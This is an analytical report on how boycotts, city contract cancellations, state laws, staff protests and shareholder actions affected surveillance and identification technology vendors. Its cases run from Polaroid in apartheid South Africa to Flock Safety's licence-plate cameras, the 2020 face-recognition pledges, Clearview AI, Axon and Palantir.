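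Jones writes that the workers won, whereas Jelonnek stresses that the company carried on as usual until it faced proof. Both accounts can be right, because the 1970 protest led to the ban on government sales, and the ban turned a distributor's routine sale into a scandal seven years later. But other pressures had grown by then. The UN Security Council had made its arms embargo on South Africa mandatory only 17 days before Polaroid left. There is little sign that the boycott hurt Polaroid's business in the meantime, since its workforce grew from about 7,500 in 1968 to more than 13,000 at its peak.

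Polaroid's withdrawal lasted, but it did little to end the pass system. The employees who defended Polaroid in 1971 had said that other American companies' identification cameras also took passbook photographs, and Kodak went on selling in South Africa until 1986, the year the government repealed the pass laws. Polaroid may have had more effect through its example than by withholding its products. Morgan (2006), in *The World Is Watching*, argues that the experiment itself was futile but led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa. He also credits it with inspiring student divestment campaigns and the Sullivan Principles of 1977, a code for how American companies should treat their South African workers.

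### From consumer brands to technology vendors

Friedman's figure of about one in four is a fair starting point for a technology company that sells to the public and faces a well-publicised boycott. It is of little use for a company that sells only to governments, because the public doesn't buy its products. For vendors in between, the chance of success is probably lower than the record in other industries suggests.

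People boycotting French wine could buy Italian wine instead, but many technology vendors have few rivals, so their customers find it harder to leave. Li and colleagues built a browser extension that hid boycotted companies from search results and tested it with members of two existing boycott campaigns, some of whom chose to exempt Amazon. If committed boycotters make exceptions for Amazon's shop, a business that runs its software on Amazon's servers is even less likely to switch providers because it objects to one of Amazon's contracts.

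Having government customers can make a vendor more or less vulnerable to a boycott. A study described in Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* tested whether politicians avoid boycotted companies. After a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the company's campaign donations, Congress invited it to testify less often, and it won fewer government contracts. A vendor with many public clients could therefore lose much more than its consumer sales. But this depends on officials wanting to distance themselves from the company. A police force or army that wants the feature being protested has no such wish, and it may value a supplier that keeps selling it despite the protest.

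Long contracts also help vendors withstand boycotts. Suppose a company has $1 billion a year in consumer sales and earns a 20 percent margin on them. If a boycott cut those sales by 13 percent for six months, as the one against French wine did, the company would lose $65 million in sales and $13 million in profit. A five-year government contract that earns $4 million a year in profit would bring in $20 million, so the company would do better to keep the contract. Few boycotts reduce sales as much as the French wine boycott did, and even fewer last as long as a government contract.

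Staff may have more power at technology companies than they had at Polaroid. Land dismissed the workers' movement as "two or three people", and the company removed the movement's leaders without visible harm to its business. An AI developer would find it much harder to dismiss a large group of the scarce specialists Belfield described.

A cloud provider or an AI developer can cut off a client directly, if the contract allows it, because it supplies its service continuously. Polaroid couldn't switch off its cameras once they were in South Africa, and it relied on a distributor to withhold film from the government.

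## Did cancelled city contracts change Flock Safety's cameras?

Flock Safety runs the database behind its licence-plate cameras, so it can change what thousands of police forces do by updating its software, which Polaroid could not. In 2025 and 2026 hundreds of local governments dropped Flock's cameras, and the company tightened its rules several times, partly because of the cancellations. However, the strictest limits appeared in states whose laws required them.

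### How the network works

A Flock camera photographs the back of every passing vehicle. Software reads the plate and records the make, model, colour, place and time. If the plate is on a "hot list" of wanted vehicles, the system alerts the police. Flock kept records for 30 days by default, though customers could choose another period.

Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) reports that Flock's network has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. The cameras read 20 billion plates a month, according to TechSpot's *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce* (2026). If every customer kept records for 30 days, the database would hold about 20 billion readings at any time.

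An officer can search her own city's camera records and those of any agency that shares with hers. A city can share with chosen neighbours, with its whole state or with the national network. When a city that shares its records leaves, officers in the cities it shared with have fewer records to search. For example, if 100 towns with ten cameras each all share with one another, an officer in any of them can search records from 1,000 cameras. If 20 of those towns leave, officers in the other 80 can search records from only 800.

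In October 2026, the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would not renew its Flock contract because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. The example comes from a database of cancellations kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers. Neighbouring Henrico County voted to leave Flock the same month.

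Flock's network can survive some cancellations, because an officer looking for a car stolen across town needs only her own city's cameras, and new customers can replace those that leave. A city that cancels may also still have cameras within its limits, as in Asheville, North Carolina, where other municipalities kept theirs after the city ended its contract.

### What set off the cancellations

In August 2025 Flock admitted to 9News, a Denver television station, that it had run a pilot programme with US Customs and Border Protection. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, had previously denied that the company had federal contracts. According to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), Langley then acknowledged another pilot with Homeland Security Investigations and conceded that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users.

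Many cities also found that they had been sharing more plate data than they knew. Santa Cruz and other Californian cities learned that their records had gone into the national network, although California law forbids cities to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. In Mountain View, the police chief had designed the programme to rule out such access, but an audit found that the system had not enforced his limits, according to Lee (2026), in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*. Flock says that each customer alone decides what to share, but Langley's admission about permissions makes that hard to accept as a full explanation.

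Federal use continued after the pilots ended because local officers could search on a federal agency's behalf. Reviews of search logs found that local police had given "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) or "immigration" as the reason for searches. Texas sheriff's deputies had also searched for a woman's car after she had an abortion.

At first, complaints about immigration enforcement swayed mostly liberal towns, but misuse by police officers worried a wider public. In August 2026 the Washington Post reported nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of using the cameras for unauthorised purposes, many of them to track partners, former partners or relatives. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reported that an internal investigation in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, found one officer had used the system more than 40 times to track a former domestic partner.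 The mayor ended the contract the following month. In August, Lago Vista, a Texas town that had backed Donald Trump by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously to leave Flock.

Flock's CEO, Garrett Langley, made matters worse by calling DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps the cameras, "terroristic" and telling customers they were under attack from activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness". The police chief of Staunton, Virginia, replied that the residents asking questions in his city were practising democracy. A few days later, Staunton announced that it was ending its contract.

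Ring's cancelled integration with Flock had less to do with the city cancellations than the coverage implied. The integration, announced in October 2025, would have let police using Flock's software request footage from Ring's doorbell cameras. Flagstaff and Santa Cruz voted to leave Flock in December and January, before the Super Bowl advertisement ran, although *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) named both in its account of cities following Ring's lead after the advertisement. Flock lost a possible source of footage when Ring withdrew, but it did not have to remove anything from its cameras.

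### How many cities left

Published totals range from about 50 to 284, mainly because the groups counted different things over different periods.

| Source of the count | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | About a year, to early or mid-2026 | City councils that refused to approve or fund a contract | Nearly 50 |
| DeFlock | January to mid-August 2026 | Contracts cancelled, suspended or rejected, and cameras deactivated | More than 50 |
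| Secure Justice | 2021 to August 2026 | Contracts terminated, suspended or not renewed | 214 |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | Contracts cancelled or not renewed, leaving out pauses and switches to a rival | 284 |

The ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) figure comes from Stanley (2026), who mentioned it in passing while discussing contract terms. DeFlock relies on volunteers and may lag behind events. Secure Justice, a California privacy group, dates each entry in its *Flock Termination Tracker* by the vote, announcement or news report. It dated 165 of its 214 entries to 2026, including 90 to August alone, about four times the July figure, according to TechSpot (2026).

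The Institute for Justice uses the narrowest definition but has the largest total because its count runs through September and October. Its list has 30 entries for the first three weeks of October and some small errors, such as listing Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, twice each.

Most entries are customer defections, since the listed reasons mention privacy, misuse, data sharing or residents' complaints. The exceptions include Greenfield, Massachusetts, which ran out of money for the cameras, and St. Louis County, Minnesota, which gave up after thieves took half of its cameras.

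Flock had about 6,000 communities as customers, so 284 departures would be roughly one in 20. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company's annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026. If the departing governments had paid an average bill, Flock would have lost about $25 million a year. The actual loss could be lower, since some were on free trials or cancelled before installation, or higher, since large cities pay more. San Diego, whose council voted unanimously in November to shut off its cameras (DeFlock The USA, *San Diego Ends Flock Contract*, 2026), had more than 550 by DeFlock's count.

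Flock said that new business far outweighed these losses. Langley told Fortune that the customer base was growing at ten times the rate of churn (Gioino, 2026, *Flock Safety has been a venture darling*). He told NPR that Flock would add seven customers in 2026 for each one it lost. The company did not disclose how many it had added, and in these ratios San Diego counts the same as a village with two cameras.

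Flock's valuation doesn't settle the matter either. Investors valued the company at $7.5 billion in March 2025, when its recurring revenue had just passed $300 million (Flock Safety (2025)), and at $8.4 billion in April 2026. Relative to recurring revenue, the valuation fell from 25 times to about 17 times. But slower growth or a change in the market could explain that, and the April valuation came before most of the cancellations.

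### What Flock changed, and when

| Date | Change | Cancellations by then | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Paused the federal pilots | At most four since January (Institute for Justice) | 9News report; Illinois investigation into data sharing |
| October to December 2025 | Blocked searches that state law forbids; required officers to choose an offence from a menu | Six by the end of September (Institute for Justice) | State privacy laws |
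| 13 August 2026 | Announced shorter retention, case codes, compulsory audits and offence filters | About 75 in 2026 by the end of July (Secure Justice) | Reports of police stalking; two bills in Congress |
| 2 December 2026 | Promised a product to prevent misuse | 284 by 22 October (Institute for Justice) | Restrictions in Florida and Texas |

City cancellations can hardly explain why Flock paused federal access in August 2025, because so few had happened by then. Public exposure explains it better. As the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) pointed out, the pause closed only one route to the data, since federal agents could still ask local police to search for them or to share log-in details.

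The August 2026 package is the change most likely to have resulted from cancellations, since Flock had lost dozens of contracts in the previous few months. But Flock also announced it days after the Washington Post's report on stalking, and Capelouto (2026) linked the two in *Flock tightens guardrails*. Most of that month's 90 departures can't have prompted the package, because Flock acted before it could have known about them. Customers kept leaving after the announcement.

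It had four main parts:

- Flock recommended keeping records for seven days instead of 30. Under a new "Evidence Mode", police can keep particular records for longer if they belong to an active case.
- A community can choose which offences outside agencies may search its cameras for. It could allow searches for stolen cars and block those for immigration enforcement.
- Officers must enter a case code for each search. They can skip this in an emergency, but the system flags the search for review.
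- Every police customer must use an audit tool that looks for abnormal searches. The system locks out a flagged user until the department has reviewed the activity.

Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that customers had until 1 January 2027 to adopt the compulsory parts, so these had not fully taken effect by early December.

Seven days is the default retention period for new law enforcement customers but only a recommendation for existing ones. Reports disagree about which it is, and Langley's announcement, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026), uses both words. Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* more precisely calls the period "recommended and default" for new law enforcement customers. Existing customers keep whatever period they have, and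 any customer may choose a longer one. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) has a contract that guarantees five years.

If every customer moved to seven-day retention, the database would shrink from about 20 billion readings to fewer than five billion. The reduction will be much smaller while thousands of existing customers can keep data for 30 days. Cities could also already choose shorter retention. Flagstaff cut its period to 14 days in 2025 and limited sharing to two local agencies, but its council still voted to leave Flock.

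The new default may have some effect because of cost. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes in its post *Too Little, Too Late* that Flock has sometimes charged customers for longer retention, and that some cities may not want to pay. But Flock says more than 90 percent of searches fall within the first week, so the change affects police little.

### The dispute over whether the changes are cosmetic

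The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* is the fullest criticism of the package. The ACLU calls the shorter retention period a possible step forward, though it wanted 48 hours. It warns that Evidence Mode could make things worse if every search preserves the records it returns, including those of drivers nobody suspects.

The ACLU considers the other measures mostly old. In June 2025 Flock introduced a tool meant to block forbidden searches, but officers got past it by typing "investigation" or "hehehe" as their reason. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, but officers could still pick an acceptable reason that wasn't true. Case codes had been optional since July 2025, and the ACLU saw no sign that requiring them would make them accurate.

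Savannah, Georgia, fired four police officers and two civilian employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit tool, which the city had been using voluntarily, exposed improper searches. Requiring every department to use the tool should catch more people. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool may be finding 95 percent of them or 5 percent. An independent evaluation could measure this, but Flock had not published one with the package.

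Flock also argues that much of the backlash comes from misunderstanding, and that its alerts are leads for officers to check. It says fewer than nine in a million alerts are wrong, though that figure includes only errors people reported. An inspector general in Los Angeles found that in two months police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

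The ACLU is right that the package did not change the basic product. The cameras still record every passing car, and officers still search without a warrant. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" and objected that police still decide whom to search for, a decision he thinks judges should make. But the compulsory audits and lockouts do alter the service for every police customer, so they count as a product altered on the scale of concessions. The seven-day period for existing customers ranks barely above a public statement.

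### Contract terms that favoured the company

Flock reduced cities' control over their data in its contracts while offering them more control through its software. Stanley compared the standard terms dated 16 February 2026 with those of the previous seven months and found that Flock had removed a sentence promising not to own or sell customers' data. The new terms also gave Flock sole control over how and in what format customers could get their data, and a perpetual right to use that data to support and improve its services. A city that leaves therefore can't withdraw the records it has already contributed.

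The terms also required private arbitration under Georgia law, widened Flock's protection from liability and made contracts harder to end, even when a council refuses to fund them. Flock said the update would simplify definitions and give customers clarity. It still says that customers own their data, which is formally true, although ownership means less under the new terms than it did before.

These terms drove some customers away. A change in the terms worried the mayor of Salem, Illinois, so the city cancelled before its cameras went up. The LAPD announced in July that it would not renew, objecting to terms on who owned the data, though it was still negotiating in September. The council in Dunwoody, Georgia, instead delayed approval twice, negotiated further safeguards and then renewed. Customers with that much patience can win terms for themselves, but those terms don't protect drivers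 in other cities.

Cancelling a contract may not turn the cameras off immediately. Richmond's contract runs until July 2027, and the sheriff of Blaine County, Idaho, planned to let his expire in March 2027. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, had Flock deactivate its cameras before its contract ended. Officials in Union Township, Ohio, and Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, decided to cover theirs with bags until they were removed. The number of cancellations can therefore rise before any fall in surveillance.

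### What state governments changed

State law had a more direct effect on the software than cancellations did. In California, Flock turned off the national search tool for the state's agencies, stopped them from setting up sharing with agencies elsewhere and added filters for immigration searches. A company spokesperson told Fortune that these guardrails were "hard-coded" and applied automatically across the state. In *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, a company notice to customers, Colwell writes that a search containing a blocked word returns no data.

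Flock's August 2026 offence filters are optional for each community, whereas Californian cities get an immigration block because state law requires it. Cities in states without such a law have only the optional filters. An officer can easily evade either control by giving a false reason, but the difference suggests that legal duties produced stronger limits than the wish to keep customers did.

Two of the early defections were in Illinois, where Oak Park and Evanston ended their contracts in August and September 2025. Both left in protest, but the grounds for it had been uncovered by a state investigation into data sharing.

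On 28 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, blocked state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Three days later, after criticism of the technology from Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, Florida's transport department barred all automated plate readers from state highways. Several local governments cancelled as a result. Hewitt, Texas, cited the loss of state funding, and four Florida counties left after the state revoked the permits. These departures don't count as customer defections because the state had withdrawn money or permits, although the Institute for Justice includes them in its total.

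Florida's order covered every maker of plate readers, so a county could not comply by buying another firm's cameras for the same roads, as a city can after cancelling one vendor's contract. The cities may still have helped bring about the order, because dozens of local fights had made the cameras a political issue before either governor acted. Defenders of the South African divestment campaign similarly argued that it helped bring about sanctions, and the argument is just as hard to test here.

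Flock also had reason to expect more laws when it announced the August package. In July, Republicans in Congress had filed at least two bills to restrict the technology. Langley has said that he supports state regulation, but the models of private politics predict that a company will limit itself voluntarily if it wants to head off a stricter law. The timing fits that motive and a fear of losing cities equally well, and Flock could easily have had both.

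### Job cuts, rivals and drones

The clearest sign of commercial damage came after the concessions. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that Flock, which had about 1,600 employees, cut its headcount by 18 percent through voluntary departures in October 2026. On 2 December Flock announced a further cut, listed in a notice to Georgia officials as 391 of 1,409 jobs. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since an 18 percent cut from 1,600 would leave about 1,310 employees, but whichever total is used, the company lost more than a third of its staff in two months.

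ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) attributes the December cuts to slower growth than expected. That is consistent with Flock's claim that it was still gaining customers, because a company that hires for rapid growth can be in trouble while its sales are rising. The counts also omit any town that decided not to sign after reading about Savannah. The layoffs are therefore good evidence that the backlash hurt Flock, though state restrictions probably contributed, and the company cited both industry-wide and internal problems.

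Alongside the layoffs, Flock promised to release a product within weeks to protect its plate readers from misuse, but it did not say how the product would work. The promise belongs at the bottom of the scale until police are using the product.

Some cities that left Flock switched to a competitor. Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 and signed a one-year deal with Axon, the police body-camera maker, and Longmont, Colorado, also signed with a rival. Fitchburg, Wisconsin, gave its police 120 days to find a provider offering more control over data. According to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, Axon's chief executive told investors that a significant number of agencies wanted to switch, but the company would not say how much business it had gained. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, remarked that Axon itself works with ICE.

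Many other places turned down cameras from Flock's rivals. Englewood, Colorado, rejected a proposal for Axon cameras when it cancelled Flock's, and Albany, California, voted against Motorola's. Tempe, Arizona, said it would not look for another provider. Bolivar, Missouri, and Sedona, Arizona, banned plate readers. The Institute for Justice leaves out places that switched vendors, so its 284 entries suggest that replacing Flock with another vendor was not the usual result, at least by October. Some of those governments could still buy from a rival once the controversy fades, especially if crime rises or a new council takes over.

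Flock may also replace the lost business with a different product. When it announced the layoffs, it called drones its fastest-growing line. Primack reports that Flock is merging the drone team into its wider technology group, while ABC News reports that its Aerodome drone business will become an independent brand with its own engineers, though these may be different parts of the same plan. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, told NPR that he worries far more about systems that combine drones, face recognition and other tools than about plate readers alone, but that the combined systems have drawn almost no large protests. A city that refuses Flock's cameras could therefore still buy its drones.

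## Have pullbacks by sellers of police and identification technology lasted?

Flock tightened its rules too recently to tell whether the limits will last. Other sellers of police and identification technology made promises between 2019 and 2023, and several have since weakened. In other cases the company kept its promise but the police found another supplier.

### The June 2020 pledges

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with sets made from other photographs. Police mostly use it to identify an unknown person. In June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, three large American technology companies announced limits on the technology within four days of each other.

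| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stop offering, developing or researching general-purpose face recognition | Won a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
| Amazon | Bar police from using its Rekognition software for one year | Extended the ban with no end date in 2021; the FBI disclosed a Rekognition project in 2024 |
| Microsoft | Sell no face recognition to US police departments until a national law exists | Widened the ban in 2024 and still had it in its terms in September 2026 |

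IBM made the broadest promise, which *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called the boldest step yet by a big technology company. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, announced it in a letter to members of Congress. The company then said it would also end its facial recognition research, according to *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020). Amazon's narrower promise exempted organisations that use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children, according to Computer Weekly.

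Most of the pressure on the companies had begun two years earlier. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, a paper by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and a third company. The worst product misclassified about 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up study found similar errors in Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon pointed out that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, but the results gave campaigners error rates to cite.

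Amazon had also lost a client, the Orlando police, one of two forces piloting Rekognition. They let the pilot lapse in June 2018 while the ACLU and some Amazon investors were objecting to it, according to Detrick (2018), *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*. The city resumed testing within months, then ended it permanently in 2019. Amazon employees also asked the company in the summer of 2018 to stop selling to police. Belfield counted that year's staff letters about immigration agencies among the campaigns that had not clearly succeeded.

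Amazon resisted all of this for two years, then gave way within three weeks of Floyd's death, which strongly suggests that the protests changed its position. The earlier research and letters probably influenced which concessions the companies made, since critics had already singled out face recognition.

The pledges also cost the companies little revenue. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the company's position, he said it was not selling face recognition to American police departments. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, presents the three decisions as a single wave, but only Amazon is known to have had police customers.

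### Which pledges held

Microsoft's pullback has held best. It still forbids the use of its Azure face recognition services "by or for" a US police department, and it can immediately suspend a customer who breaks the rule. In May 2024 it extended the ban to the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. It also barred police anywhere in the world from using that service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

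Microsoft's tighter terms are some evidence against the idea that companies limit themselves only to head off a law. Congress was still debating guardrails in September 2025, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, so the threat of a law had receded, yet Microsoft had tightened its terms. But a ban that costs almost nothing is easy to keep. The ban also names police departments and not federal agencies, so whether it covers an agency such as ICE is open to argument.

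Amazon has not formally ended its ban, but only Amazon enforces it, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept to it. When Amazon extended the ban in 2021, it didn't say why or for how long, according to the Associated Press. The campaigner Evan Greer complained to Common Dreams (2021) that Amazon could "flip the switch" and resume sales at any time. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI could use the face recognition features. Rekognition also identifies objects and reads text, so the project may not have violated the ban.

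On 30 April 2026 Amazon stopped offering new customers the Rekognition features that analyse streaming video and large batches of images. This was probably not a concession. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* gives no reason connected with police or privacy. Existing customers keep both features, and the notice refers others to guidance on running frames from a video stream through the ordinary image service.

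IBM's promise was the first to fail. In 2023 The Verge and the newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM replied that the work was not "general-purpose" face recognition and did not involve mass surveillance. Krishna's letter had used both phrases, so the defence fits its wording, but few readers in 2020 would have expected the promise to allow a face-matching system for police.

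It is hard to measure how far other suppliers filled the gap, because some agencies didn't know which systems their staff were using. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the federal firearms bureau track employees' use of outside face recognition systems. The bureau had not fully done so by March 2026, because the Justice Department had put its policy on hold. The best-documented substitute is Clearview AI, a small company that kept selling to police while the large ones pulled back.

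### Amazon's shareholders

Investors had tried to restrict Rekognition a year before the pledge. In May 2019, 2.4 percent of Amazon's shareholder vote supported a request that the company stop selling the software to governments unless its board concluded that the software did not threaten civil rights. About 27.5 percent supported a separate request for only an independent study of the risks.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, controlled about 16 percent of the votes. If every share was voted and he opposed the study, about 33 percent of the other votes supported it (27.5 ÷ 84), and a majority would have required almost 60 percent of them (50 ÷ 84). Vanguard and BlackRock, two large index-fund managers, together held more than 10 percent. A resolution that they and Bezos all oppose needs about two-thirds of the remaining votes.

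Bezos's shares made the 2019 request for a study much harder to pass but did not decide the result. By 2022, similar requests were winning about 40 percent of the vote. Bezos then controlled roughly 13 percent, so close to half of the other votes were in favour. Without his shares, a narrow defeat might have been a near-tie.

Even a majority vote would not have forced Amazon to act, because the resolutions were advisory. Unlike the large owners in Broccardo and colleagues' model, Bezos had little money at stake, because Rekognition must have earned a tiny share of Amazon's income. He was more likely reluctant, as founders often are, to let outsiders choose the company's customers. The votes put the issue on record and let Amazon's board see support growing, but Amazon did not announce its moratorium until thirteen months after both resolutions failed.

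### Clearview AI

Clearview sells a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a photograph, and the app looks for the same face among images the company has copied from social media and other websites, often against the sites' rules. The company had about three billion images in 2020. According to The Verge Today, BuzzFeed News found that thousands of companies had used the app, including Walmart, Macy's, Bank of America and the National Basketball Association.

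Clearview dropped its private clients in May 2020, promising to "avoid transacting with non-governmental customers anywhere." This was the company's decision rather than a customer defection. Clearview made the promise while defending a lawsuit under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get a person's consent before collecting a scan of their face. Many of the businesses had only used free trials, so Clearview would have lost no revenue from them if they had left. Google, Facebook and Twitter, whose sites supplied many of the photographs in Clearview's database, demanded by letter that it stop copying them, but it kept the database.

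The ACLU sued under the same Illinois law and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also bars sales to Illinois state and local police until 2027. Clearview had already said it would leave the private market, so the private ban mainly made that promise enforceable. The police ban went further than anything the clients had achieved, but it is temporary, and police in other states could keep using the app.

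In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement in a separate class action against Clearview. Because Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, the settlement gives the people in its database a claim to 23 percent of the company's value, so their compensation grows if it sells more face searches to the police.

Governments have kept Clearview in business. According to Biometric Update, in early 2025 the company had $16 million in annual recurring revenue and contracts with many local police forces, but was not yet profitable. It had struggled to win federal work, and multiple countries had ruled it illegal or blocked it. Federal demand then rose, and in September 2025 ICE awarded it a contract that Biometric Update valued at $9.2 million, more than half a year's revenue. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* put the purchase at nearly $4 million, which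 may be the amount committed up front. Investigating assaults on officers is one purpose given in the procurement records.

Customs and Border Protection gave Clearview licences to its National Targeting Center and Border Patrol intelligence units in February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. Biometric Update reported in December 2025 that Dallas police were considering an expansion that would give the city the most extensive local face recognition programme in the country.

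Federal investigators have also used the software on protesters. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes a 2026 court filing about Isaac Sant, one of 15 people charged in federal investigations of protests in Minnesota. Homeland Security investigators ran a photograph through Clearview, and the search returned pictures of the wrong people, which government databases then linked to Sant.

The court cases accomplished more than the clients did, but both restricted private buyers. Clearview's remaining business is the one civil liberties groups worry about most. The public can also still search for faces online by subscribing to the website PimEyes.

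### Axon's armed drone and its ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun weapons, body cameras and the software that stores police video. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts, which influenced the company for several years. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), nine members credited the board with keeping face recognition off Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

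In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8 to 4 against. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also drew up controls for the trial. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan. Axon would install armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that streamed live video. The board had never discussed using drones to stop mass shootings.

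Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted its Taser drone project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The resignations almost certainly caused the halt, given the timing and Smith's public commitment to the project only four days earlier. Axon lost no sales or engineers through the resignations, but the members could embarrass the company because it had been citing their advice as a reason to trust it.

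Axon's pause was less complete than it sounded. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that by April 2023 Axon was again describing stun-armed robots as a long-term opportunity. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones and ground robots, some of which can distract a suspect with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. *Axon Brings Sky-Hero Tactical Robotics Suite to U.S. Public Safety Agencies* (McNabb, 2025) reported that Axon was offering these machines to local police across the United States.

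Axon had not shipped a Taser drone to anyone by 2023, and its annual report for 2025 lists drones and Taser weapons as separate products (Axon, 2026). The product the board opposed has therefore stayed off the market for some time. But police forces had never bought it, so they did not lose a product they already had, and no rival had to replace it.

The board's other achievement did not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Smith called the test "early-stage field research", not a product launch, according to the Associated Press. *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) describes the 2019 decision as a pause until the technology was ready. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the Edmonton police had not obtained the approval they needed, Biometric Update reported.

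Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice fits this case closely. Axon replaced the board with an advisory council that one of its own executives leads and that reviews only a limited number of products each year. Barry Friedman, the former chair, could still criticise the Edmonton trial to journalists, but he no longer had a vote on it. Smith's defenders can answer that the software improved between 2019 and 2025, which is true of the industry generally. The members who resigned could reply that Axon had just shown it would ignore a vote it disliked, so staying might have achieved no more.

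The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes non-violence, proposed that Axon abandon armed drones. Each Axon share carries one vote, so Smith has no special class of shares to block such a proposal. The company opposed it, claiming that drones could have replaced lethal force in 57 percent of the fatal police shootings it analysed, but gave The Markup no details of that analysis.

Axon's customers showed little sign of objecting to this. Its revenue rose from $1.19 billion in 2022 to $2.78 billion in 2025, and its existing software customers were spending about 25 percent more than a year earlier. In 2025 it also entered the market for fixed licence-plate cameras, which allowed it to take over Denver's contract from Flock.

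Federal sales grew as well. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced that the Department of Homeland Security had chosen its drone-detection system. The following month it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and became Skydio's exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to Resilience Media's *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (2026). Four years after the armed-drone plan collapsed, Axon had become one of the main sellers of police drones.

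### Palantir

Of these companies, Palantir has faced the most kinds of pressure and conceded the least. Its software joins a client's separate databases so that staff can search them together, and ICE is a long-standing customer. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) describes how ICE has pooled personal information from federal agencies, state and local governments and private companies to track immigrants, their families and their allies.

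In 2019, more than 200 Palantir employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Alex Karp, objecting to the company's work for ICE. Palantir renewed the contract that August for about $49 million. In May 2025, 13 former employees published an open letter accusing the company of abandoning its founding principles. By then ICE had awarded Palantir another $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a platform for immigration enforcement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

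Karp has said he expects to lose employees over the company's politics and accepts this. Resignations therefore give critics little influence over him, and may even help him by removing dissenters.

Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, fared no better as an investor. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had sold its Palantir shares, worth about $24 million, because it feared that the company's work for Israel might implicate Storebrand in breaches of international law. Palantir was then worth around $100 billion, so Storebrand had owned roughly 0.02 percent of it. By the end of 2025 the share price had roughly quadrupled, and a gain of perhaps $70 million had gone to whoever bought the shares. This is consistent with Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation, which predicts that such a sale will have little effect on a large listed company.

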